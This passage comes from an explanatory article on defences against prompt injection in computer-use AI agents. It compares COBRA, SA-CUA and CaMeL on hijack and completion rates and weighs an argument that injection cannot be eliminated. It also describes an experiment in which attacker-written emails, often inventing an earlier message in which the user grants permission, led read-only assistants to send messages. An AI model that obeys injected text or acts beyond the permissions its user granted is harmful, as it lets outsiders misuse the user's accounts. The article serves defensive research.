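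COBRA wrongly stopped a legitimate action in only four of 138 harmless runs on its own benchmark. The larger drawback is that planning blind reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. On 361 general computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, an ordinary agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0 per cent. COBRA completed 38.8 per cent with the same model in both of its roles. These tests used only the list of approved websites, which doesn't stop an attack within a site. The stronger protection needs a description of each site's operations, and few sites have an obvious reason to publish one. The researchers' software for generating these descriptions covered every operation needed in 18 of 25 website tasks, and a person would still have to review them.

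Some values also never pass through the point where COBRA runs its checks. If a shop's checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement or customer review could show a false one.

### Letting the planner see part of the screen

Seip and colleagues let the planner see only content that an outsider could not have written. Their system, SA-CUA, first covers the whole page or document, then uncovers parts, such as a menu or the label beside a form field, that match rules about each site's layout. The rules rely on the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that software provides for tools such as screen readers. Anything the rules miss stays hidden, so a gap usually deprives the agent of information instead of exposing it to an attack. The system also blocks clicks and typing in the covered areas.

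Many tasks depend on something in those areas. Suppose the user asks for a software package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one. A quarantined model reads the name, but the planner can't see or use it yet. Without looking at the post, the system first uses sources it already trusts to list acceptable names. It then checks the recommended name against that list by a fixed rule and releases it to the planner only if it matches. The post can make the check fail, but it can't change which names are acceptable.

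The table shows results with the open model Qwen3.8-27B as planner. A task counts as hijacked if the attack worked in any of three runs, while completion rates are averages.

| Test | Ordinary agent | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 RedTeamCUA tasks, hijacked | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| The same tasks, completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| 78 tasks with a false value planted, hijacked | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
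| The same tasks, completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| 36 harmless OSWorld tasks, completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| 99 harmless web tasks, completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

With SA-CUA, the agent kept most of its usefulness on the attack tasks, which the researchers had in mind when they designed the defence's checks, but lost close to half of it on the harmless tasks. CaMeL scored much lower here than in its developers' own tests, but a rival team ran it this time, used different planners and did not take the best of several attempts.

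Much of SA-CUA's loss in task success comes from hiding too much of the screen. On 160 hand-labelled screens, it hid all of the roughly 6,500 pieces of untrusted free text, but it also hid 62 to 77 per cent of the trusted elements, depending on which model wrote the rules. Other tasks fail because no independent source exists. If a user asks for a laptop that meets certain conditions, the relevant details may appear only in the seller's own description. SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, or 4.2 times as many when it could reuse stored text.

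Its guarantee has limits too. Users must list the websites and contacts they trust, and the researchers treat GitHub as an authority even though anyone can publish there. The system prevents outsiders from controlling the agent but does not stop the agent from posting confidential information publicly by mistake.

### Can injection be eliminated?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support their case against fixed policies with a short proof. Imagine two situations that look identical to the agent, a refund request with a genuine approval and one with a forged approval. Since the agent sees the same thing in both, it must pay with the same probability, p:

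- it wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p
- it wrongly pays the forged one with probability p

When genuine and forged payment requests look identical to an agent, the share of genuine requests it rejects and the share of forgeries it pays always add up to 1. An agent that pays 90 per cent of these requests rejects 10 per cent of the genuine ones and pays 90 per cent of the forgeries. Better training can change the share of requests the agent pays, but can't reduce the sum of the two error rates.

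The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show how often such a pair of situations occurs. The researchers acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can check. For example, a digital signature or a question to the user would distinguish the two cases. SA-CUA's comparison with trusted sources is one such check. When it has no source to consult, SA-CUA refuses, which is equivalent to setting p to zero.

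The result also doesn't show how much the errors cost. As an invented example, suppose one such request in 1,000 is forged, a wrongly paid refund costs £500, and a wrongly refused one costs £5 of someone's time. Paying every request then costs an average of 50 pence per request in fraud, while refusing every request costs nearly £5 per request. Paying is cheaper until about 1 per cent of requests are forged, but attackers who learned of the policy would have a strong incentive to raise that share.

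The paper's experiments are less convincing evidence of impossibility. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revised them up to 15 times. The user had allowed the assistant only to read. With revisions, the attacker got the assistant to send a message in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent without them. The best of these emails worked 63.3 per cent of the time when sent unchanged to GPT-5.4. The most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user giving permission.

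A harness could check that claim against its record of what the user told the agent. CaMeL would not need to check, because a planner that had seen only a request to read and summarise would write a program with no step for sending email. The experiments therefore show how easily current models accept a false claim of permission. The impossibility argument applies only to tasks in which the user wants the agent to act on what strangers say and nothing else can confirm it.

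Official and company statements mostly treat prompt injection as a risk to contain. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that developers can ever eliminate it, and Anthropic responded to Rehberger's attack on auto mode by recommending isolation and network limits.

Foerster and colleagues, by contrast, say that their design makes it "structurally impossible" for an attacker to add an action to the plan. The two positions are compatible because David C is describing a model that reads instructions and untrusted text together, while CaMeL's planner never reads the untrusted text. Developers can therefore rule out injected commands by design, if users accept an agent that fails at many more tasks, but they can't rule out false statements about the world unless the agent has some independent way to check them.
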